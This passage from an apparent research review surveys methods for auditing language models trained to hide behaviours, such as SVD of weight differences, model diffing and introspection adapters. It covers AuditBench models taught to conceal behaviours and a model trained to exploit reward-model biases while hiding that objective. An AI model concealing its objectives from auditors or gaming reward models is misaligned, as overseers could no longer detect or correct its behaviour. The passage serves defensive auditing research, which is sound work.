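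Some of the difference between SFT and KTO could therefore come from the change of method alone. One control would be to apply KTO to the behaviour models using good and bad replies unrelated to confession. If that made the behaviour just as hard to read, the cause wouldn't be concealment. However, readability fell steadily from no concealment to SFT to KTO. Since SFT concealment lowered it without a contrastive loss, the change of method is less likely to be the full explanation.

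### Recovering the behaviour from the weights

Some methods avoid the question of recall by looking for the behaviour in the weights. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the difference ΔW between the fine-tuned and original weight matrices. Singular value decomposition splits it into parts, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction, v, in the layer's input and adds to one direction, u, in its output, with strength σ. The method keeps only the first part of every matrix and adds it to the original model. The resulting model is then asked about its unusual traits.

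This should work if the first part contains the behaviour and the weaker parts contain the concealment. The post measures how far the first part dominates with the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

For example, suppose a matrix has a behaviour component of strength 5 and a concealment component of strength 2, along separate directions. Its stable rank is 29/25, or 1.16, and keeping only the stronger component removes the concealment. But if the concealment had strength 6, the method would keep it and discard the behaviour. Most of the matrices in the example adapter, from a Qwen 3 14B version of an AuditBench model, had a stable rank between 1 and 2. A few directions therefore dominate these matrices, but stable rank can't be used to determine what those directions do.

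The researchers put 15 questions to each of the 56 reduced models and gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. They repeated the experiment nine times. Half of the document models had been trained to conceal their behaviour with SFT and half with KTO. GPT-5 identified the behaviour in 85% to 98% of attempts for document models and 18% to 38% for transcript models, the latter no better than plain chat.

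The high success on document models fits the idea that KTO leaves the behaviour stored and adds something that prevents the model from reporting it, as expected given that the behaviour adapter was frozen. The post's explanation for why the method works remains unverified, as its authors acknowledge. The poor results on transcript models are also unsurprising, because even if the method removed all the concealment, these models would confess only about as often as they did before KTO.

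*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* adds a method that needs only the models' output scores. It compares the scores that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give each token, then amplifies the differences. The reference can be the fine-tuned model itself with a safety prompt. Amplifying the differences brings out words that the fine-tuned model would normally be very unlikely to write. The method performed as well as the weight method. This result suggests that concealment lowers the final scores of some revealing words but leaves a recoverable trace.

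Other tools also use weights. *LoRAcles* trains language models to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them, and reports the best results so far on AuditBench. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour. This training brings out the behaviour more in models that already have it, and distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B.

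### Training a model to report on itself

An introspection adapter is a LoRA adapter that makes a secret-keeping model describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that made each copy report its own behaviours. They added this adapter to the AuditBench models, which they had not used to train it.

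An auditing agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the best white-box tool tested. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their behaviour at least once. Even if all six failures were KTO models, 22 of the 28 KTO models succeeded.

A single correct description is weak evidence, because the adapter often invents behaviours, especially ones like those in its training data. Two transcript models provide better evidence. They never disclosed their behaviours when questioned or attacked, but disclosed them in 22% and 26% of replies with an introspection adapter.

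*WaXup* trains a more robust version and reports its improvement separately for each kind of concealment. For transcript models, the rate of correct descriptions rose by 5.1 points (28% relative) with SFT and by 7.3 points (44% relative) with KTO, which implies final rates of about 23% and 24%. KTO therefore gave these models little or no extra protection against this method, although it makes models much less likely to confess when asked.

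This would be expected if KTO mainly stops stored knowledge from reaching the reply. However, an introspection adapter changes the model it is attached to. It may bring back a fact that the unmodified KTO model no longer recalls, so its success doesn't show that the fact was present in the original activations.

### Models without a weaker version

Marks and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to exploit the biases of reward models, which score replies during training, and to hide this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective, and sparse autoencoders were among the methods that helped. The model's training included DPO against disclosure, so strong concealment doesn't always prevent researchers from reading a secret. But the teams also had other evidence, and the study didn't include a less resistant version of the model for comparison.

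An open replication based on Llama 3.3 70B has 52 known biases, such as a preference for writing whole numbers with a decimal point. When Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions, it reported two of these biases. With an introspection adapter it reported 16, but its answers never mentioned trying to score well with reward models.

The weight method had limited success on the same replication. Keeping only the strongest part of each matrix revealed none of the biases. Keeping two or three parts revealed three biases. The most it could have revealed was ten, because the auditor made only ten guesses. With three parts, the auditor also began to suspect that reward models were involved. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* suggests that a model with many behaviours spreads them over more directions, which would explain why the first part wasn't enough.

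The replication could provide another pair of models with weak and strong concealment, because its developers used DPO to suppress disclosure. Researchers would need checkpoints from just before and just after that training. They could then apply the same autoencoder or oracle to both and see whether the objective became harder to read. Any training on the biases themselves would have to be complete by the earlier checkpoint, or the two models would differ in more than concealment.

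Some models conceal information even though nobody built them for an experiment. Prasanna and colleagues point to work by Casademunt and colleagues (2026) on politically censored open-weight models. These are more realistic than models that play a fictional assistant, but harder to use for this question. Outside researchers usually can't separate the censorship from the rest of the training, and the models may have learned the censored facts from ordinary text. A decoder built from the same model may also know those facts, as Jakkli and colleagues found with their oracle.
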